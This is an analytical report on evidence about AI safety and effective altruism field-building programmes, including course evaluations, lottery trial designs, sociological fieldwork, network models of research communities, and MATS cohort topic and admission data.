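In one such comparison from 2025, participants said how far they agreed that people should put what the evidence shows to be best ahead of what they emotionally prefer, a central idea of EA. Their answers hardly changed, but they already averaged 6.05 out of 7 at the start, which left very little room for the score to rise. The answers are therefore almost no evidence about the course's effect, though they do show that Leaf attracts teenagers who agree with the idea or know what they are expected to say.

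A clear rise would not have shown that the course worked either. Leaf's summer 2025 programme took only five hours a week for five weeks, and some of the teenagers would have changed their minds that summer anyway, through reading, talking to friends or thinking about university. A comparison group would have gone through the same summer, so subtracting its change from the participants' change would remove the change common to both groups.

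Participants' answers at the end of a programme can also poorly predict what they do later. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* reports that participants in a 2022 summer residential seemed to change their views on which causes mattered most, but that their longer-term engagement was disappointing. A follow-up study of a 2023 fellowship also had disappointing results, and Leaf then gave residential programmes lower priority. By 2024, its most promising results came from online fellowships on particular subjects and causes, though those results also relied partly on what participants said about their own plans.

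### Two studies from outside the movement

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested something close to one week of an EA course. They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. The students had enrolled in a general philosophy class and didn't choose the topic, so vegetarians signing up for the sessions on meat can't explain the result.

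Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. Students were also given meal vouchers to measure their choices, but too few students used them for the researchers to detect any effect.

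This is good evidence that an article and a discussion can change what people do as well as what they say. The receipts avoid the worst problem in AAC's trials because they recorded purchases without a survey, although more than half of the students had no receipts in the data. The other group had a class of its own, so nobody was turned away. But changing career is much harder to do and to reverse than buying less meat, so we can't estimate from a seven-point fall in meat purchases how many people would change career after an eight-week course.

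*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) examined the effects of a two-week economics course on US federal judges, who were already well established in their careers. Almost half of federal judges attended the course between the 1970s and the 1990s. Judges were not assigned to it at random, so the study compared each judge's decisions before and after attending, and used judges who had not attended to account for changes affecting all courts. It analysed published opinions from the federal appeal courts and about a million criminal sentences.

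After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, reached more conservative decisions in economic cases, ruled against regulators more often, and gave harsher criminal sentences. This kind of comparison can't entirely rule out that judges chose to attend just as their views were already changing. But the range of effects matched what the course taught, which makes it plausible that two weeks of teaching influenced highly experienced professionals for years.

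The judges could act on what they had learned in their existing jobs. They decided cases every week, so even a small change in their thinking could affect many people. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a course for officials or engineers who already make relevant decisions. The number who move to a safety organisation would be the wrong measure of that course's success.

A 2023 analysis by Nargiza and colleagues, cited by Charity Entrepreneurship, gives a little more support for teaching people about careers. It pooled nine studies of careers guidance in schools, with 1,433 pupils. Guidance improved pupils' career-related skills, knowledge and beliefs by 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.65. These outcomes are similar to the changes in plans that AAC measured, and are an equally indirect measure of whether someone gets a job in research.

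### A lottery at the admission line

Programmes that reject many applicants could run a trial without rejecting more people than they already do. Staff would first admit the applicants they were sure about and reject those who were clearly unsuitable, then draw lots among the rest for the remaining places. Application scores predict later performance poorly, especially among similar candidates, so the draw would probably not make the cohort any worse.

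The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Suppose that 5% of borderline applicants would enter the field without the course, and that an offer of a place raises this to 10%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which give a multiplier of 7.85. The number needed in each group is then:

**n = 7.85 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432**

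The trial would therefore need about 860 people. It would need more if some winners never attended, or if some of the people who lost the draw took a similar course elsewhere, because both would make the groups more alike:

| Assumption | Enter without an offer | Enter with an offer | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every winner attends, and no one else finds a similar course | 5% | 10% | 860 |
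| A fifth of winners never attend | 5% | 9% | 1,270 |
| The same, and a tenth of the others find a similar course | 5.5% | 9% | 1,720 |
| The effect BlueDot estimated for its 2022 course | 30% | 36% | 1,920 |

No university group could run a trial this large alone, but a large provider could. If a course had 150 borderline applicants in each round and places for half of them, it would reach 860 people within six rounds. The largest trial in the table would need less than a fifth as many people as BlueDot has already taught. Several providers could also run the same lottery and combine their results if they agreed beforehand on what counts as entering the field.

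A research fellowship has fewer participants, but its effect may be much larger. Suppose MATS filled 60 of its roughly 120 places by lottery from 300 strong applicants. If 30% of those who lost the draw later worked in AI safety, one round would be enough to detect a rise to about 50% among the winners, but would very likely miss a rise to 35%. Mentors would have to accept some fellows they had not ranked first, and arranging this may be harder than meeting the statistical requirements.

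Organisers should ask all applicants at the start for permission to look up their public job history, and tell them that some places will be decided by chance. Someone who doesn't know who won the draw should then classify the job of everyone on the original list. Checking after one year and again after three would help to distinguish people who entered the field because of the programme from those who would have entered later without it.

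Putting the comparison group on a waiting list would be kinder than rejecting them, but once they took the course, there would be no untreated group left for later comparisons. A waiting list would suit questions that can be answered within a few months, such as whether participants apply for more jobs.

A lottery would not measure the course's effect on applicants whom staff admitted or rejected outright. The course might help a complete beginner more or less than someone near the admission cutoff. A lottery could also overstate the gain to the field, because winners and losers may compete for the same jobs. If a winner takes a research post that would otherwise have gone to a loser, the difference in the number of researchers between the two groups grows by two, although the field's total is unchanged.

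## What fieldwork and first-hand accounts report

A course may change participants' minds because they find the arguments convincing or because they want to fit in with new friends, and even a well-run lottery for places would not show which. Most of the evidence on this comes from sociologists and journalists who have watched or interviewed people in the movement, and from insiders who have written about what bothered them.

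### How a community comes to share beliefs

The main academic study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), in which Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Shazeda Ahmed began the study in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding EA and longtermist projects heavily through his FTX Future Fund. They studied four of the community's activities: online community-building (web forums and careers advice), forecasting AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

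Ahmed and colleagues mainly argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Ahmed described this process in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview for the philosophy podcast Overthink. Newcomers, many from computer science, mathematics or physics, read the same few books, including *The Precipice* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They find jobs through 80,000 Hours and post research on web forums without peer review, and other members quickly build on it. Members take these ideas with them as they move into companies, universities and policy organisations.

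The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. The authors say this is close to a real career path, but they don't estimate how many people follow it. The student was already worried about the ethics of AI and looking for like-minded people, so the group may have influenced them less than the story suggests.

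Ahmed's interviews suggest that people can belong to this community without accepting all of its beliefs. Most of her interviewees were earnest, but not all believed in longtermism or called themselves effective altruists. Some people she met wore EA-branded clothing but said they just liked the community. Others came for the money. On another podcast, Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who used FTX grants to buy time away from teaching and didn't look into the ideas behind the money.

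She also told Hendrix that forum users had advised one another to leave out or play down a project's links to EA. If that is common, outsiders may think several organisations have reached the same view independently, even though they share funders and friends.

Ahmed criticizes the field as well as studying it. She considers much of the concern about extinction speculative and wants policymakers to focus on harms that AI already causes. Her paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power in the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors chose this process partly because earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative or too sweeping, so the study probably had sympathetic reviewers. Studying how a community comes to share a belief also can't establish whether the belief is true, since people may agree because the evidence is good.

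*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to describe a risk of "epistemic monoculture" and notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of adversarial testing. Outsiders could then check the community's claims even if its members kept reading the same books and hiring their friends.

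### How much members disagree

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe a lasting conflict inside the movement between people who want to fund radical technological breakthroughs and people who expect steady progress guided by experts. They combined three earlier studies, one of which included 46 interviews with people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, and added 15 interviews on AI safety.

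Their interviewees also doubted the movement's own methods. One said that large expected values in longtermist arguments were "kind of like magic numbers". Another said that "everybody is self-taught" among the main advocates for particular causes. The interviewees still compared causes and estimated value in broadly the way that Ahmed and colleagues describe, though they could disagree about the answers.

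*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. They most often described a catastrophe in which an unaligned AI takes over, but some disputed the assumptions behind that story. When asked about the community's mistakes, they mentioned insularity and a lack of independent thought. Because the interviewer had asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others, the answers show that experts disagree when invited to. The interviews are weaker evidence of what newcomers hear in reading groups.

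More fieldwork is under way. In May 2025 Ahmed presented early findings from interviews with people working on AI alignment (Science & Justice Research Center, 2025). An anthropology project described by the UCLA Bedari Kindness Institute will look at how people convert to EA in the United States and the Netherlands, which bears more directly on how courses affect participants.

### Criticism from inside the movement

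Carla Zoe Cremer, who has researched existential risk, objects to effective altruism's preference for "value-aligned" people. She argues that alignment can come to mean accepting a whole package of views, and that members then defer to a few respected leaders instead of checking the arguments. Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia University's EA group, argues that university groups reward students for agreeing and try to convert them quickly.

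Theo Hawkins's *Bad omens in current community building* makes the most detailed case against student recruitment. Organisers introduced EA by reading from prepared scripts and recorded details of conversations in contact-management software without asking. One admitted they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves that could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher. Hawkins found it odd that many organisers didn't see why this would put people off.

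Hawkins begins with five people, including the author, who stayed away from EA or came to it late:

| Person | Contact with EA | What kept them away |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins | Looked into the university group | It seemed too eager, and other students said it wanted to trick people out of their future income |
| A friend in a career 80,000 Hours recommends | Went to an introductory talk | Felt that she couldn't half-join |
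| A friend at another university | Took an introductory fellowship | Organisers thanked him for his objections but didn't answer them |
| A friend working in statistics | No events that Hawkins knew of | Thought EA was a cult |
| A friend starting work in an EA cause area | Heard about it from Hawkins | Never came across an event in her field |

Only one of the five had taken a fellowship, so the list is mostly evidence about EA's reputation among students. Two were already working on problems that effective altruists care about, so the movement may not have lost them in any important sense. The student group's manner delayed Hawkins, who got involved later, after meeting older effective altruists who argued carefully and never tried to recruit anyone.

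Hawkins worries more about which students stay. Suppose two students attend their first session. Alice, who has heard many clever arguments for strange causes, disputes an assumption and is thanked, but the discussion carries on as if she hadn't spoken. Bob arrived at university without a plan and is delighted to find one. An organiser whose success depends on the number of "highly engaged" members will spend the next week with Bob, who may then become an organiser and recruit people in the same way. If this happens at many universities, the movement will slowly lose people who pick holes in arguments, although they may be the best at deciding which problems matter most.

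Ashley Lin was glad that uninterested participants dropped out, but Hawkins would reply that attendance records look the same for Alice and an uninterested student. At the London School of Economics, open-mindedness was negatively associated with engagement, which fits Hawkins's account but was probably due to chance. Hawkins called the model speculative and was not confident that the movement's standards of reasoning had declined.

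People often treat three separate complaints as one: that the readings omit serious critics, that groups reward agreement, and that facilitators know too little to answer objections. An organiser could fix the first by changing the syllabus without addressing the other two.

### Critics on the syllabus

The first complaint is the easiest to check. The week of criticisms makes up about 16% of the total reading time in CEA's current online course, and week 5 also includes an essay against longtermism, so the standard course does not leave out critics altogether.

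The timing of the main criticisms is easier to fault. Participants reach them in week 7, after the weeks on existential risk, longtermism and AI. In CEA's September 2023 round, an average of about 82 of the 140 participants attended each session. If week 7 was typical, about four in ten missed that discussion, and they may well have included the people who found the earlier weeks least convincing. CEA could move one strong objection into each week without adding reading time.

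A count of minutes also doesn't show which critics are missing. In *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a 2023 report for the *Harvard Crimson*, Scott and Wall-Feng found that Harvard's syllabus that spring mentioned race only in the overview of the week on animals, where it used slavery to illustrate how people can exclude others from moral concern. Someone on such a course could read a good philosophical case against longtermism without encountering the political criticism that Ahmed and others make.

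Ahmed also recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that EA presents newcomers with widely acceptable causes, while its core members care more about AI and transhumanism. Recruiters do often begin with poverty. When 34th Street (2026) visited the revived EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, a student told the audience that training one guide dog in America had cost about $40,000 in 2013, while surgery for a blinding eye disease in Africa cost under $20. But CEA publishes its syllabus, so anyone can see that a third of the reading concerns existential risk.

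Gleiberman's argument fits some groups better than it fits the syllabus. Harvard's course covers global health, development and animals, but Zazie Huml recalled that the group "was only focused on longtermism and AI" when they joined. Huml felt it was the wrong community for them until another member said it would support new projects. Huml then led several on global health. Courses that advertise AI safety from the start, such as BlueDot's, avoid this problem.

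### Whether groups reward agreement

Scott and Wall-Feng watched one session of Harvard's Arete fellowship. Two student leaders discussed terms from the reading, such as "counterfactual impact" and "neglectedness", with three participants and a fourth who joined later. The reporters thought it felt like a university class. Participants asked whether their own interests should affect which problem they worked on, and whether some emergencies need a response before anyone calculates the impact. The leaders were happy to discuss both questions and didn't press for an answer.

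The leaders then asked which of GiveWell's four top charities each person would fund. One participant preferred the charity ranked fourth. Another wondered whether communities could grow vegetables rich in vitamin A instead of receiving supplements. The participants did disagree, although the exercise started from GiveWell's shortlist. The organisers had also steered the reporters towards the week on global health, which gives participants less to argue about than the weeks on longtermism or AI.

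Harvard participants criticised the movement freely in interviews. Harold Klapper had argued with people at a Boston event about whether it would be better to kill all wild animals, on the grounds that their lives are bad. He concluded that people who buy into a whole movement end up with terrible answers. Jōsh Mysoré questioned how much EA spent on food and socials, but valued the dialogue it created. He had joined to challenge his own humanist views. He loved poetry but planned to study computer science and linguistics instead, because he didn't think poetry would help people enough.

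Groups could still reward agreement more subtly, with warmth, attention or an invitation to a retreat. Trevor Levin, then co-president of Harvard's university-wide group, wrote that most of the important thinking at a retreat is social and emotional. He argued that this differs from manipulation because retreats help people act on values they already hold. The Blue and White, a student magazine, reported that participants at Columbia met in an apartment where two student members lived. Some people speak more freely in a home than in a classroom, but others find it harder to disagree with their hosts.

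The people who benefited describe the same attention that worries the critics. In Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says that students in Harvard's AI safety group kept reminding him to apply for things and seemed to believe in him. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, attended a 2022 workshop where the spending per person was "kind of absurd", which he took as a sign that his thinking about the problem was worth something. He left convinced that AI safety mattered but with less faith in theoretical alignment research, so the attention hadn't made him agree with everything.

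Other people react badly to the same intensity. Cherwell's *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me* (2025) describes a conference in Berlin that its writer attended at barely 17, about a month after first hearing of EA. Most people at the writer's table cheerfully agreed that the movement was fanatical in a quasi-religious way. Members who can joke about this are not simply obedient, but a month is very little time for a teenager to weigh the arguments.

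Unlike these stories, the evidence from Impact Academy's Future Academy includes the number of participants. The three fellows put off by an intense organiser were 12% of those who started. This was a single programme with an unusual amount of residential time, but the figure suggests that such reactions are common enough for organisers to look for them.

To test whether groups reward agreement, organisers could ask participants each week how much they agree with the main claim and hide the answers from facilitators. They could then check whether people who disagreed received fewer invitations to retreats, one-to-one meetings and facilitator roles than people who agreed and attended just as often.

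### Facilitators and difficult objections

Hawkins was troubled that some people running student groups had known about EA for less than a year. In 2023, one of the two chairs of Harvard's course had taken it only a year earlier. Such organisers may be excellent hosts, but some of the arguments they have to explain are hard. A student discussion leader at Williams College told the student newspaper that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future lives (The Williams Record's *How best to do good*). A participant might ask how people who will never exist can lose anything. Philosophers have argued about that for decades, and a facilitator who has read one chapter on it will probably have to admit they are unsure.

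Admitting this would be better than building on the disputed claim and never returning to it, as the organisers did with Hawkins's friend. A facilitator can write the objection down, look for the best reply and bring it to the next session. This depends less on expertise than on honesty and half an hour of work. If nobody finds a good reply, the group has still learned something about the argument.

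*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* also warns that participants may skim the readings, notice they are confused, and leave believing the conclusion anyway. People who learn weak arguments may do useless research or fail to persuade machine learning researchers. The post considers the opposite view too, that people can do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI is dangerous. This seems right for an engineer on an established project, but much less so for a new researcher choosing what to study.

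One response has been to encourage organisers to develop their own views on AI safety instead of repeating other people's. Hawkins welcomed this but doubted that it would solve the recruitment problem, because an organiser can understand AI very well and still put people off. BlueDot's move to facilitators with experience in the field should help with technical questions, but it may help less with doubts about the field as a whole, since those facilitators have chosen to work in it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk from AI may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks by building their own intellectual world. Inviting a sceptical academic to one session would let participants hear an objection from someone who believes it.

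### Harms and benefits

Bergal, whose team funds many of these programmes, accepts that they can do harm but still expects them to be "very positive in expectation" when "thoughtful, high-context individuals" run them. Hawkins was complaining about organisers who had little context. Both could be right if experienced staff do a lot of good and some student groups, run by people a few months into the subject, do damage. Bergal's survey respondents credited student groups more often than any other programme, so a funder can't drop these groups and keep the benefits.

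The survey can't show how much harm groups do, because it covers only people working in the field. If a group brings in two researchers and puts off one person who would otherwise have joined, the field gains one researcher on net, but such a survey would count only the two who joined. First-hand accounts like Hawkins's show that some people had a bad experience, but not how many. Bergal chose the success stories and Hawkins chose the friends, so comparing the number of each would tell us nothing about the typical participant.

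In CEA's September 2023 round, 15 people came to one session and never returned. Hawkins warns that such people tend to give vague answers so that organisers will leave them alone. Someone from outside the movement would have a better chance of learning from them how many were busy, how many were bored, and how many had raised an objection that nobody answered.

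## Whether shared programmes make a field more uniform

A field can become more uniform because its programmes attract or admit people who already think alike, because the readings persuade people who arrived with other views, or because a few mentors and funders decide what everyone works on. When people leave a course because nobody answered their objection, the remaining group also agrees a little more. Each cause needs a different remedy. A better-balanced syllabus won't help if everyone agreed before week 1, and advertising more widely will do little if mentors give every newcomer the same few topics.

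### Telling the causes apart

Suppose 20 people start a course and ten of them accept longtermism. Twelve finish, and nine of those accept it, so agreement has risen from 50% to 75%. Perhaps seven doubters and one supporter dropped out, and nobody changed their mind. Or perhaps four people from each side dropped out, and the course persuaded three of the six remaining doubters. Organisers could tell these cases apart only if they had recorded each person's view at the start and kept the answers of those who left.

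| Cause of uniformity | What organisers would find |
|---|---|
| Similar people apply or get in | Participants already agree before the first session, or agree more than rejected applicants do |
| The readings change minds | The same people's views move closer together, and those of people who lost a lottery for places don't |
| Dissenters leave | Individual views hardly change, but people who disagreed at the start drop out more often |
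| Mentors and funders set the topics | Fellows arrive with varied interests but work on similar projects, and the projects change when the mentors do |

No programme has published all of this. The economics course for US judges is good evidence that teaching can move a profession's views in one direction, but Animal Advocacy Careers found no noticeable effect of its course on attitudes. The evidence that dissenters leave comes mainly from critics' own accounts. There are better figures on who applies, who gets in and what they work on.

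### When researchers share results

Philosophers have built simple mathematical models to work out when agreement harms a research community. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers deciding whether to use a new treatment. They put the probability that it is better than the old one at 0.33 (A), 0.49 (B), 0.51 (C) and 0.66 (D).

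1. Each researcher uses the treatment they think is better, so only C and D try the new one. Everyone already understands the old treatment, so A and B learn nothing about the new one from their own work.
2. The new treatment really is better, but C and D both get slightly discouraging results. A result like this has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.
3. All four hear both results. Each multiplies their odds in favour of the new treatment by (0.4 ÷ 0.6)², or 4/9. D's odds fall from 0.66 ÷ 0.34 = 1.94 to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. A, B and C fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32.
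4. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody uses it, and no further evidence can correct the mistake.

There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that this happens in the first round. If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have fallen only to 0.56, and D would have kept testing.

If the example continues into later rounds, someone who gets good results 60% of the time has a (0.4 ÷ 0.6)ⁿ chance of ever having *n* more bad results than good ones. If the four researchers share everything, they give up once they have two more bad results than good ones, which has a 4/9 (44%) chance of happening. If C and D work separately, D also gives up after two more bad results than good ones, but C gives up after one more, which has a 2/3 chance of happening. The chance that both give up is 4/9 × 2/3, or about 30%. Working separately therefore makes it more likely that someone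 discovers the better treatment, though that person must then convince the others.

Zollman simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers who shared results only with a neighbour on either side settled on the better method more often than those who shared with everyone, but they took much longer. Across all possible networks of six people, the share of possible links present in a network predicted success better than any other common measure. A run of unlucky results reached fewer people in a sparse network, so someone was more likely to keep testing the better method.

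### How often this matters

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated these simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the two methods almost equal success rates, 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues found that, in a group of ten, the sparse network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%.

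The sparse group's advantage also shrank as groups grew or as researchers collected more data in each round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method 99.12% of the time and the sparse group 100%. But the connected group took an average of 20 rounds, while the sparse group took 1,977. Few people would accept a delay that long to avoid an error that occurs less than 1% of the time.

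So restricting communication helps only when a small group has little data and the options are hard to tell apart. Those conditions could apply to a handful of people working on a new approach to AI safety, where it may take years to find out whether the approach works, but they don't fit a large field with clear experimental results. Even when they do apply, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that researchers share everything they find and either keep testing an approach that currently looks worse or demand more data before abandoning it.

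A syllabus also differs from the communication in these models because it can change people's opinions before they have collected any data. The four researchers' starting probabilities average 0.4975. If a course moved all four to that average, none would try the new treatment, even though their average opinion had not changed. The group needs C and D to be more optimistic than the others, at least for a while. If a course instead made all four equally optimistic, they would all test the treatment.

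Uniformity may also depend on whether people share arguments or conclusions. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute between two theories of combustion, phlogiston and the oxygen theory that replaced it. Half of the simulated researchers observed how much gas a burning substance absorbed, which both theories could explain. The other half observed changes in its mass, which favoured oxygen. All began undecided. When the groups shared only their beliefs about what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

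Here, hearing other people's conclusions helped the gas observers, who had weaker evidence, because the mass observers had evidence they lacked. A facilitator's belief that AI is the most important problem adds very little if it comes from the same three readings the participants have just done, but more if it comes from years of research. Facilitators could help by explaining how they reached their view as well as what it is.

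### Dividing the effort

Even when researchers agree about which approach is best, they shouldn't necessarily all work on it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, which everyone thinks more promising, or guesswork and toy models. All of them choose the X-rays, and they haven't found the structure. Each made a reasonable choice, but the group would have had a better chance if some had tried the models.

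Kitcher gave a formula for the best division. Suppose *N* people are available, *p₁* and *p₂* are the chances that each method succeeds with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If each additional person helps a little less than the last, and at most one method can work, the number who should use the better method is:

**n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k**

With 100 researchers, chances of 60% and 30%, and *k* = 0.05, the group does best if 57 people use the better method and 43 use the one everyone agrees is half as promising. This split gives the group an 83% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 100 choose the better method, because the last few dozen people to join it would add almost nothing.

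The answer changes if a method's benefit grows more slowly as people join it. With *k* = 0.005, all 100 should use the better method, because there is still plenty for them to do. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If getting a method's full benefit takes at least the whole workforce, everyone should again choose the better one. A very small field may therefore be right to concentrate on one method, and should spread out as it grows.

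*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that keep scientists exploring different options can also delay agreement on a theory that works. The aim is to keep several approaches going long enough to compare them properly, and then to move people to the ones that do best. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* points out that moving people is difficult in practice. This makes training and recruitment important, because someone who spends a fellowship learning one method may use it for years.

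### Who believes what in effective altruism

Elsey and Moss analysed about 3,000 responses from late 2022 in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*. After accounting for several characteristics, they found that people who were more engaged, male, white or younger were more likely to favour longtermist causes over those that help people in the near term. Engagement had one of the strongest associations, and ethnicity only a slight one. Being a student made little difference once they accounted for age.

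Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% only to near-term ones. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. Any of the first three explanations in the table above could account for this gap. Longtermists may get more involved because the movement offers them more to do, involvement may move people towards longtermism, or people who prefer global health may drift away.

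A smaller follow-up survey a year later gives some support to the idea that people arrive with their interests already formed. Elsey and Moss asked whether respondents would still have got involved if the community had not worked much on the causes that interested them at the time, and 31.5% thought they probably wouldn't have. People may misremember what first attracted them, but if those answers are roughly right, the community's choice of causes affects who joins, even before any course could change their views.

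Members still disagree widely. In the 2022 survey, 46% agreed that our impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed, with relatively few in the middle. Asked in the follow-up to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of 30% to global health and development, 23% to AI risks, 19% to farmed animals and 16% to other existential risks. Highly engaged members were more likely to say they had learned a lot from people who prioritised different causes, which suggests that deep involvement doesn't simply close people off.

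Most introductory courses recruit at universities. Younger people already lean towards longtermism, so campus recruitment may make the movement more longtermist even if the syllabus changes nobody's views. A course aimed at mid-career professionals might bring in more people who favour near-term causes, even with the same readings.

### Who applies to a fellowship, and who gets in

MATS has published applicants' gender for four cohorts. The table is based on MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* and includes only people who stated their gender. "Passed" means they met the mentors' standard for admission, which MATS had to estimate for the two earliest cohorts.

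| Cohort | Women's share of applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across the four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. Women are still less than a third of applicants, so most of the imbalance arises before anyone reads an application. MATS would probably reduce the imbalance more by recruiting in different places than by changing how it scores applicants. The share of women has risen in every cohort, but it is not clear whether MATS or a change in the wider field caused this.

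In Huang's model in *Landscapes and Bandits*, demographic diversity helped a group most when its members approached problems in similar ways. If that holds for real research, a programme dominated by one style of work would gain more from demographic diversity than one that already uses many methods.

MATS also tests whether applicants agree with it about risk. In summer 2026, applicants ranked several AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose rankings matched most closely and 3.8% of the fifth whose rankings matched least. The top two-fifths by agreement made up about 59% of the shortlist.

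This doesn't prove that MATS rejected people for disagreeing. Applicants who know the field well probably give answers closer to the reference and also have better research records. The formula that decided which empirical-track applicants reached the mentors did not include the agreement score, yet many low scorers had dropped out by then. But MATS's analysis recommends keeping the score as a cheap and effective screen. If staff use it that way, they will select directly for agreement, and a well-informed applicant with an unusual view of AI risk could lose a place.

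MATS could check this by having someone who can't see the rankings judge applicants' research, then comparing equally able applicants who gave different rankings. It could also ask applicants to explain their rankings, because a thoughtful defence of an unpopular ranking is better evidence of understanding than a correct guess at the expected one.

### How concentrated academia already is

Many people in the field come from a few universities, and the groups that researchers credited in the 2020 survey were concentrated at four universities. Rose reports that 8% of respondents to the same survey had been undergraduates at Oxford, 8% at Cambridge and 7% at MIT, almost a quarter in total. At least 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics at some stage, compared with roughly 45% of undergraduates at Harvard.

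Academia is concentrated too. Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, found that about a fifth of universities had trained 80% of the US-educated faculty they studied, and that five universities had trained roughly one in eight. A field can therefore depend on a few institutions without reading groups or shared fellowships.

The people in the 2020 survey look more concentrated in a few universities than US academics, since three universities account for a larger share of them than five do of US faculty. But Rose's figures are for first degrees and Wapman's are for doctorates, and well-connected advisers chose whom to survey. A fairer test would compare where AI safety researchers and other machine learning researchers took their doctorates.

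### Who chooses the topics

The best evidence of uniform research comes from MATS's fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of participants' presentations featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. MATS had about 60 participants when it estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. Staff worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the field, and they planned to reduce interpretability's share.

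By winter 2025, MATS had deliberately moved places from interpretability to evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and to oversight and control (ways of supervising AI systems and limiting the damage they can cause). The later figures use different measures, but they show a clear change:

| Cohort | Share on interpretability | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 52% | Presentations that featured it |
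| Summer 2025 | 17% | 11 of 63 research posters, leaving out security |
| Around January 2026 | 26% | The head of MATS's breakdown of the programme |

The summer 2025 figure comes from counting the projects that MATS (2025) lists. Oversight and control had the most posters, with 21, followed by evaluations with 14. Ryan Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that evaluations made up about 27% of the programme, interpretability 26%, oversight and control 18%, work on how AI agents behave and cooperate 12%, governance 10% and security 9%.

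So many applicants probably didn't lose interest in interpretability at the same time, so the fall suggests that the choice of mentors strongly affects what fellows study. But research was also changing. Kidd pointed out that much of the work on AI control was impossible until more capable models existed. To separate the two explanations, MATS could compare the topics applicants preferred with the ones they ended up working on.

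Interpretability's 52% share may have been reasonable. In the example based on Kitcher's formula, 57% of researchers should use the better method even though the other method deserves a serious effort. Whether 52% was too high depends on how promising interpretability was and how quickly extra people added value, and nobody has good estimates of either.

### How mentors and funders narrow the choice

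For winter 2025, 87 researchers applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for only about 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and chose among those between 5 and 7 partly to increase the variety of research. According to the Cognitive Revolution interview, the more recent committee had 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and leaders of organisations.

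Kidd said that this committee has tended to give governance researchers low ratings, even though many of its members are governance researchers. He thought good governance research was harder to do and that other fellowships already specialised in it. The share of places for governance had hardly changed in two years. Keeping it low is sensible if people can easily find those other fellowships, but if each programme leaves a subject to the others, too few people may work on it.

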